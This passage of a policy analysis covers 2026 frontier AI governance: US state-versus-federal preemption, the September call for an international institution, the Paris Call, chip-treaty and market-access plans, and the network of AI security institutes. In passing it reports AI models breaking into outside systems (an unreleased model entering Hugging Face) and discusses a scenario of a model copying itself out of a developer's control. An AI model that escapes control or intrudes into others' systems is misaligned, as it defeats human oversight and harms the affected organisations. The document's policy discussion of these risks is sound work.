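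A White House letter had more effect than the order. In February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, defeated a sitting state senator in a June primary and plans to bring the bill back.

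The dispute nearly defeated the most developed federal proposal in Congress. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be absorbed into the federal system. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the moratorium. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

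The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and put the frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act, whose narrower clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says this would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a similar draft in September, which combined an override of state AI laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models.

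By late November, the main House proposal no longer limited how protective state laws could be. Trahan's published summary of the revised FRONTIER Act said it would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the bill may have lost its Republican co-author over the change.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January, which makes a federal ceiling on state rules even less likely. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, said in 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard, but he now says he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. Any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and his administration still wants a single national standard. *November 2026 US Tech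 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may move faster than Congress, partly because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

### Patchwork or template

Opponents of state AI laws argue that a company operating nationwide should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. In January 2026, R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress for a temporary override so that businesses would have one predictable standard while Congress worked on a lasting framework. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

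These figures are weak evidence about frontier AI. Most of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI across the economy, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The 131 laws cover AI of every kind, while Tam's survey of frontier safety rules lists only four states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate at which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. That is a real contradiction, but it comes from a different area of law. Schruers also worried about small businesses, but most frontier proposals include revenue and computing thresholds meant to exempt them.

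Supporters of state laws reply that the first laws become the template for later ones, so the rules converge without anyone imposing a single standard. There is good evidence for this in the United States, where New York built on California's law and Illinois then added auditors. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought the federal draft drew on all three state laws. The draft's heaviest duties fell on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in Fiefia's Utah bill. The Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act also share a threshold of 10^26 total computing operations used to train a model.

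The copying is not exact, however. Under the Californian and New York laws, a "catastrophic risk" involves deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, but the June federal draft dropped that condition. A model that contributed to hundreds of smaller accidents might therefore count under the federal definition but not under the state ones. Such differences are manageable for a developer with a large legal department, but they are more of a problem for anyone combining reports from several jurisdictions, because the same event may appear in one set and be missing from another.

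The template has also spread partly because it requires little of companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Similar laws save companies money and give governments comparable rules, but they may add less safety than their number suggests. Because the borrowing is between American legislatures, it is also weaker evidence that the United States and the EU will end up with compatible rules, since Congress has no particular reason to copy the EU.

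Fiefia, who defends state legislation, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as deepfakes and children's safety for the states. California's November proposals depart from that division and would make the patchwork objection much stronger. If two states both require a published safety framework, a developer has some extra paperwork. But if Congress passed the MONITOR Act and California gave itself shutdown powers, the federal government could approve a model and California could order the developer to turn it off. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke at the same debate as Schruers, thinks courts could resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules in the ordinary way. They probably could, but a court case may last longer than the emergency that led to the shutdown order.

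## The case for one international institution

Although a court can settle a conflict between California and the federal government, no court can make the United States, China and the EU apply the same rule to frontier AI. If one of them restrains a developer, that developer may fall behind competitors in the others. Supporters of a single international institution want governments to create a body that sets common standards and checks that every member applies them.

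Supporters of a single international institution start from the fact that a model built in one country can do damage in any other. The Straits Times reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this reason in September for wanting international safeguards.

Competition is the other argument for a single institution. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome slower development, and Hassabis added that this would take international cooperation. Amodei thought it would be very hard to get a binding agreement in which both sides slow down, according to Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

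How strong the institution must be depends on what the competitors want. If two developers would both prefer to be careful, and each races only because it expects the other to, an inspector who can show each that the other has slowed down is enough. But if each would most like to race while the other is careful, it will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, so the institution also needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating. Hassabis and Amodei spoke as if they would be careful if their competitors were, but their investors and governments may well prefer to race even then.

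### What developers and their employees have asked for

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a post warning that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors with little human help. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It did not offer to stop alone, and EM360Tech reports that it wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to take part, with agreed conditions for starting and ending a pause and someone to check that companies complied.

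OpenAI followed a few days later with a post in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". One of the company's main goals, according to the same post, was an automated AI researcher, which is close to the technology Anthropic had just warned about. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that both companies were expected to sell shares to the public within the year.

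OpenAI and Anthropic can race while asking for a slowdown that applies to everyone without contradicting themselves, if stopping alone would achieve nothing. But they give up little by asking until someone creates a way to impose the slowdown, and it would preserve their lead over smaller competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought Anthropic was right to give the warning but had understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

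Altman made a more specific proposal in a newspaper article on 1 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He called for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. That access would give countries a reason to join, but they would also be accepting American leadership, which makes it hard to imagine China as a member.

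Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition to the US government that followed the Hugging Face break-in. They wrote that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist. The employees asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026).

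The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Some of them had doubts, which The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected from the comments they published alongside the statement:

- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.
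- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.
- John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, mainly wanted to build awareness that coordination was needed. He would rather the companies designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

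The petition is good evidence that people who build these models fear an uncontrolled race, but much weaker evidence for an international institution, since Schulman, at least, would prefer to start with something closer to self-regulation.

The Straits Times reports that by September, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. OpenAI also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The White House accord the three men's companies signed at the end of that month committed them to controls and audits, but not to slower development.

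### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The heads of government who took up the idea came mostly from countries without a leading developer. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains three demands:

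1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
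3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first demand should be addressed to governments. Companies can promise to test their models, but only governments can make testing mandatory. The third demand is cautious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the leaders proposed only that states meet when a threshold is crossed, which would not itself stop a training run. They did not create an agency or decide which thresholds would trigger a meeting (Hindustan Times, 2026).

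Twenty-two people representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at launch. Besides the two Nordic sponsors, they included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By late October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

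The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that President Trump vowed two days before the launch not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The absence of the two leading AI powers is the call's greatest weakness. An institution made up of its signatories could write a standard for frontier models but would have almost no frontier developers to inspect.

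Britain and France seem to have stayed out for a different reason. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some absent governments may have wanted to lead their own initiative. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred to develop safety standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. France held a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days after the call. There, Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and adding common tests and a system for reporting serious incidents.

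On 9 November President Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a campaign group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Finland also supported the Paris text, so the two efforts may merge. For now, governments that all favour international oversight are promoting it through the UN, the G20 and a separate French declaration.

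The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks all of this distracts from laws that already exist. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he argued the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Spielkamp has a point about the summer's break-ins, but his remedy depends on the American government wanting to prosecute American developers. It would also do nothing about developers in countries that don't want to prosecute them.

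### How the proposed institutions would work

The leaders left the design of the institution open. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the campaign groups CeSIA and The Future Society launched in September 2025, give more detailed plans. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr set out a third plan in an October 2026 commentary summarised by PYMNTS.

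| Proposal | Who would join | What would trigger action | What would happen to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip treaty | Probably the United States and its allies, without China | A training run above a set amount of computing power, or a finding that a country does not meet the agency's standards | The company could have its run halted, and the country could no longer import large numbers of advanced chips |
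| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Ideally all states, perhaps starting with a willing few | A model or use that crosses an agreed prohibition | National regulators would penalise the company; the organisers propose no penalty for a state |
| LaForge and Orr's market-access plan | Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members | A developer seeking to sell a model in their markets | The developer would lose access to those markets |

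**Belfield's four institutions.** Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, builds his scheme on the chips used to train frontier models. It would work in roughly this order:

1. A developer planning a training run of more than about 10^26 operations notifies its government and submits a risk assessment. That was about five times the computing power used for GPT-4. The figure would rise over time, so that only a few models were ever covered.
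2. Auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, so that a company cannot easily train a model in secret.
3. Independent evaluators test the model during and after training, and the regulator may refuse to let the company release it.
4. An International AI Agency writes common standards for these national rules and checks that each country applies them. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then add remote monitoring, and might eventually send inspectors into data centres.
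5. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency has not found compliant. Sales can resume if the country changes course.

The chip treaty would provide the penalty that the September call lacks. Belfield thinks the penalty would hurt because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile is soon out of date. The treaty would also need few members to work, since the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Of these, only the Netherlands was among the September call's first signatories.

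Like the IAEA, the agency would have a "dual mandate" to promote the technology's benefits as well as police it. It could offer poorer members help with skills and computing power.

But the penalty would fall mainly on countries that import chips. Belfield expects objections from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips and, when he wrote, had no effective rules for frontier AI. Penalizing the United States would be much harder, because American companies design most of the chips and its allies would have to withhold the machines and factories those companies depend on. The Netherlands and Taiwan seem unlikely to do that to a country that helps protect them. China already faces American export controls on the same chips, so the threat of losing them has less force, though Belfield argues that his treaty would give China a way to regain access.

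His fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models at highly secure sites. He argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than development by large technology companies or a single state. It would also turn the governments responsible for oversight into developers, and the agency would have to inspect the most important project of its most powerful members.

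The organisers of the red lines campaign want governments to ban certain AI uses and behaviours. Their examples include giving AI control over nuclear launches, releasing models that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation or that nobody can shut down. A treaty would list the prohibitions, provide a way to verify compliance, and set up an independent body to oversee both. Each government would then write the bans into its own law, license advanced systems, and punish companies that broke the rules.

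Governments can agree on a ban more easily than on a complete system of regulation, because those that disagree about almost everything else can still oppose self-copying AI. More than 300 prominent figures have signed the call for red lines, up from just over 200 at its launch, which Transformer covered in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The organisers report that the same six areas of danger came up independently at each of their workshops with diplomats and researchers.

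The campaign endorses no particular red line. Gizmodo observed at the launch that it left the details, which are the hard part, to governments. One proposed ban, for example, would cover systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without human permission. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI in their research, so a treaty would have to specify how much improvement is significant and what counts as permission. The organisers asked for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, governments have not produced one. Semafor doubted from the start that the United States and China would slow down enough to adopt red lines.

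LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers use their existing control over access to their markets. Participating governments would make that access conditional on one set of safety requirements, including independent audits and mandatory testing before release. A developer that refused would lose all the participating countries' markets at once. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a common agenda, with red lines, before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

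This plan does not require the United States or China to sign, and it could start with the countries that are willing. Its penalty is also more believable than Belfield's, because governments often ban the sale of products that fail a safety test. The EU market is already large enough that most developers want to sell there, and adding India and Japan would make the combined market very hard to abandon.

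Even so, middle powers might lose a confrontation. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that it is unrealistic for them to seek leverage over American and Chinese AI development, and that safety advocates there should work on making the use of AI go well at home. A government that shuts out a leading model also denies it to its own hospitals, companies and security services, so each member of the coalition would be tempted to let the model in. The United States could also retaliate. Brookings cites the June export controls on Anthropic's models as a sign of how exposed countries are when they depend on foreign AI.

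A rule about sales, like a power over releases, also does not cover models that a developer keeps for internal use, and internal use is where an automated AI researcher would be most valuable. Middle powers could make market access depend on how a company handles its internal models, but they would then have to inspect laboratories in California. Belfield's scheme deals with this problem better because it begins before training.

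### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Belfield compares training a frontier model to enriching uranium. Both need a scarce physical input and large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. He cites projections that the largest training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Advanced chips also come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each sensitive item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

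Linking inspection to trade also has a nuclear precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries outside the IAEA's safeguards. This arrangement has lasted, and 178 countries now belong to the agency. Belfield says most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations, though some critics say it has failed.

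The comparison no longer holds once training is finished. Nobody can copy enriched uranium, but a thief who obtains a model's files can easily copy them, and so can anyone if the developer publishes them. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible and argues only that inspectors can control the training. His scheme therefore depends on developers keeping their models secure. When he wrote in 2024, no developer had security that would probably keep out cybercrime gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services.

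Physics also fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls as researchers find better methods. Belfield says his proposals would be much less convincing if such improvements became large. This is a problem for the whole case, since Anthropic and OpenAI want coordination precisely because AI may soon speed up AI research. Dangerous models might then need too few chips to reach the agency's threshold. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more companies.

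The NPT also differs in whom it restrains. It accepts that five states have nuclear weapons and requires inspections only in the others. It was designed mainly to stop more countries from catching up, whereas people who want to slow frontier AI need an institution that can restrain the leaders. Belfield recognises that his chip treaty might be called unfair, as the NPT has been, but the larger problem is that it could work as the NPT does and leave the most advanced developers free to race.

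The red lines organisers also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member and whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention is probably a better precedent for prohibiting a specific AI capability, although a government can count tonnes of nerve agent more easily than it can prove that no laboratory has a self-copying model. The organisers also point to the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which middle powers concluded without the largest military powers. Those treaties may have changed what other countries consider acceptable, but an AI treaty without the countries that build frontier models would leave most of the danger unaddressed.

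Inspections could be slow to start even if every important country joined. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would have similar fears about inspections of their data centres. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not agree on its model arrangement for inspections until the early 1970s.

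Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, which may be too slow if automated AI research is as close as the employees believe. His first steps are much quicker, because AI security institutes can test models together and agree on methods without a treaty. The Atlantic Council would also build on that cooperation, but without a central agency, because it objects to having a single overseer.

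## The case for a network of cooperating bodies

Governments can test models together and warn one another about incidents without a treaty. Supporters of a network want to build on that work and leave it with the many bodies that already do parts of it. The Atlantic Council takes this position, and Komaitis (2026) argued for it in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, three weeks after the September call.

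Komaitis, a specialist in internet governance, supports the call's demands on testing and incident reporting but is doubtful about its proposed international institution. A few companies hold most of the computing power, money and expertise, so governments depend on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. A new institution would not change that by itself. Komaitis would rather see more countries learn to test models themselves and then connect their institutes.

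A network can try several methods of testing AI agents at once. The science is young, and a single agency would have to choose an official method before anyone knew which tests predict real accidents. If Singapore and Britain test agents differently, each can adopt whichever method works better.

A network can also survive the failure of one of its parts. The World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. One member could stop appeals because only one body heard them. Some other members have since set up a substitute among themselves, which is roughly how supporters would expect a network to recover.

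The last advantage is speed, since a network can start with whoever is willing. Governments agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, and the institutes had run a joint test by November.

### The comparison with the internet

Komaitis takes his model from the internet, which is global although no single organisation runs it. Separate bodies do narrow jobs:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let different networks exchange data.
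- Regional registries coordinate the supply of numerical addresses in their own parts of the world.
- ICANN, a non-profit organisation, coordinates identifiers that must be unique worldwide, such as domain names.

His best example comes from computer security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the people trying to stop it had no organised way to cooperate. A coordination centre followed in the United States, but it never became a world authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them so they could share what they learned.

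For AI, Komaitis wants an evaluation in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi, and a benchmark from Singapore to be reproducible elsewhere. Local testers would also find different problems, since a researcher in Nairobi may notice flaws involving a language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The network would need common standards, secure ways to share sensitive information, accreditation for institutes that handle frontier systems, and controlled access to the models. Access is probably the hardest to get, because the institutes can't grant it to themselves.

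Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. The incentives also differ. A network operator that ignored the internet's technical standards could not exchange data with anyone else, so the standards hardly needed enforcing. An AI developer can ignore a shared evaluation method and its model will run just as well. Nearly everyone who fought the Morris worm wanted it gone, whereas a developer may prefer that nobody hears about an incident. The internet was also less leaderless than the comparison suggests, because the US government oversaw ICANN's central functions through a contract until 2016. The comparison is good evidence that a network can spread methods and warnings, but much weaker evidence that it can make a reluctant company cooperate.

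### The costs and benefits of centralising

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none in charge of the others. In climate policy, for example, UN treaties, development banks, small groups of large emitters and alliances of cities each govern part of the problem.

AI already has a regime complex. Geith and colleagues (2025) coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions. A new international agency would therefore have to take over work from existing bodies or fit in with them. The number is weak evidence of how well the present arrangement works, since institutions can form a regime complex even if they ignore one another.

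In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp use the history of international institutions in other fields to set out the trade-off between one central body and many scattered ones. They found that a central body has more political power and costs less to take part in. A rich government can send experts to every forum, but a poor one may have to choose between them, so a system of many forums can unintentionally exclude countries.

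Central bodies tend to be slow and hard to fix. World trade talks, for example, have taken longer as membership has grown. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach cuts of 38%. A central body also has to choose between strict rules, which keep some countries out, and rules mild enough for everyone to accept, which may achieve little.

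Other effects depend on how governments design the institution. When there are many bodies, governments can go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body will probably give them the answer they want. This often weakens rules, but it can also allow governments to agree on rules that would otherwise have stalled. For example, the governments that wanted to ban landmines left a stalled UN negotiation and concluded their treaty elsewhere.

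Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central institution covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for some time and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate. AI has advanced so quickly since 2020 that a slow negotiation would now do more harm than it would have then, and so would waiting for a hundred institutions to organise themselves.

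### The network of AI security institutes

The AI safety institutes that governments linked after the Seoul summit are the clearest case of separate bodies organising themselves. They began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

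In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes a more technical job. That may help the network last, because a government that dislikes safety regulation can still send scientists to compare measurements. But two institutes could agree on how well a model can carry out cyberattacks while their governments disagree about whether to allow its release.

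Its first three joint exercises became steadily harder:

1. In November 2024 the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on general knowledge, on making up answers, and on its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
2. The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi.
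3. By July 2025 they had moved on to agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those of cybersecurity.

The first exercise's finding about method is useful to any government that reads test results. If two institutes can get different answers from the same test on the same model, two developers' reports about different models are even harder to compare. Finding and removing such differences is slow, but it needs no political agreement, and the institutes are well placed to do it.

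Anyone can download Llama, though, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission to test it. Most leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers, and a dangerous new ability would probably appear first in a model that nobody outside the company had seen. The network has no power of its own to demand access to such a model.

### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) would give the network more work and bring developers into the same arrangement. President Macron announced it after a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The call starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. It names the institutes' network as a way to make evaluations more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions.

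The signatories made commitments in three areas:

1. **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing models and managing their risks. It covers misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control.
2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will maintain ways to shut the models down. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
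3. **Warning.** The parties will share information about serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Under the first heading, the signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists what the repository "could" contain, including testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The Canadian broadcaster Global News expects a standard format to be clearer than the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own models. It would also help countries that have no institute of their own. But signatories would most likely classify the most worrying results as sensitive, such as how far a model can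 help someone make a pathogen.

The shutdown commitment covers models during training and internal use, so it would apply to an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The commitment on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives evaluators little access could argue that it doesn't have to give them more. The parties will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

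Even the official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups. The list on Government.nl, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

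The Canadian list is probably more reliable. Japan took part in the meeting but did not join the declaration, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, citing the French presidency, lists the governments that attended. Together with France, they are the same nine as on the Dutch list, so the Dutch government may have copied a list of participants. But the declaration was open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page, so Britain or Sierra Leone could have signed later.

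The wording also differs. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. This has no legal effect, but it is an awkward start for a project meant to make governments' reporting comparable.

CeSIA, the French campaign group, criticised the lack of enforcement, as did Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa. He told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had not worked before. Stanciuc points out that the declaration sets no shared risk limits. A developer could therefore publish a frightening test result in the correct format and carry on.

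A supporter of networks can answer that national law should provide the penalties. If the EU or Canada wrote the common evaluation methods into its own rules, a developer doing business there would have to follow them. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but this promise requires almost nothing in a country whose government has recognised no standards.

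### Who signed which text

The September call was for political leaders, while the White House accord was between President Trump and a group of companies. Only the Paris Call was open to both governments and developers. In the table, a dash means the text was not meant for that signatory. The September column shows who signed at the launch, and the Paris column follows the Canadian list.

| Government or developer | September call | White House accord | Paris Call |
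|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | – | No |
| United Kingdom | No | – | Unclear |
| France | No | – | Yes |
| Germany, European Commission | Yes | – | No |
| Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | – | Yes |
| India, Japan | No | – | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | – | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI | – | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI | – | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers | – | No | No |

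No Chinese government body or company signed any of the three documents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting, but his government signed neither international document. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both, but none of them has a developer on the scale of OpenAI or Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore the main link between the American arrangement and the Paris one.

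These gaps do less harm to shared tests than to warnings. A shared test is useful even if Google has not promised to use it, because an outside evaluator can run it on any Google model that is open to the public. A warning has to come from whoever knows about the incident. Of the three developers whose models entered outside systems this summer, Meta has not signed the Paris Call. Meta's case and Anthropic's involved the same fault at the same contractor. An early warning from Anthropic might have led Meta to check its own tests sooner, but Meta has not promised to send such warnings through the Paris arrangement and cannot count on receiving them.

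Japan's absence has a different cause. Its chief cabinet secretary said, according to ASCII.jp, that Japan should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. At the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi advocated the Hiroshima AI Process, the framework Japan launched through the G7 in 2023, and promised to host an AI summit soon. Switzerland is preparing the Geneva summit, Britain wants to work through the G20, and China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Each host has some reason to prefer its own forum. Cihon and his co-authors worried about the burden of multiple forums on small countries, which must now follow all of these or let others decide for them.

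### Planning a joint response in advance

Even if every developer shared its warnings, the recipients would still need to know what to do with them. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers and governments have neglected this problem. Developers' safety frameworks focus on prevention and include very little about how a company would work with others if prevention failed.

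Mengesha's paper maps the work on AI risk from the developer outwards to society. Testing, usage policies, audits and regulation receive most of the attention, while the paper describes incident response, coordination between sectors and crisis management as "ad hoc / underdeveloped". One neglected scenario is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. It is unclear who should act first, or whether anyone should shut down the computers the model has reached. The argument rests on a reading of the main developers' policies and earlier research, without a systematic count, but it fits the July break-in, which Hugging Face had to contain without OpenAI's help.

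Mengesha blames incentives more than carelessness. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for a crisis, but the company pays for the staff and accepts the delays. A vague plan also leaves executives free to bargain with regulators and competitors later. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players can avoid a shared disaster only if together they contribute enough money. When they do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to hold back. Developers are in a similar position when they disagree about where the danger begins and cannot see one another's plans.

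Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, a Scenario Response Registry (SRR), which would work like this:

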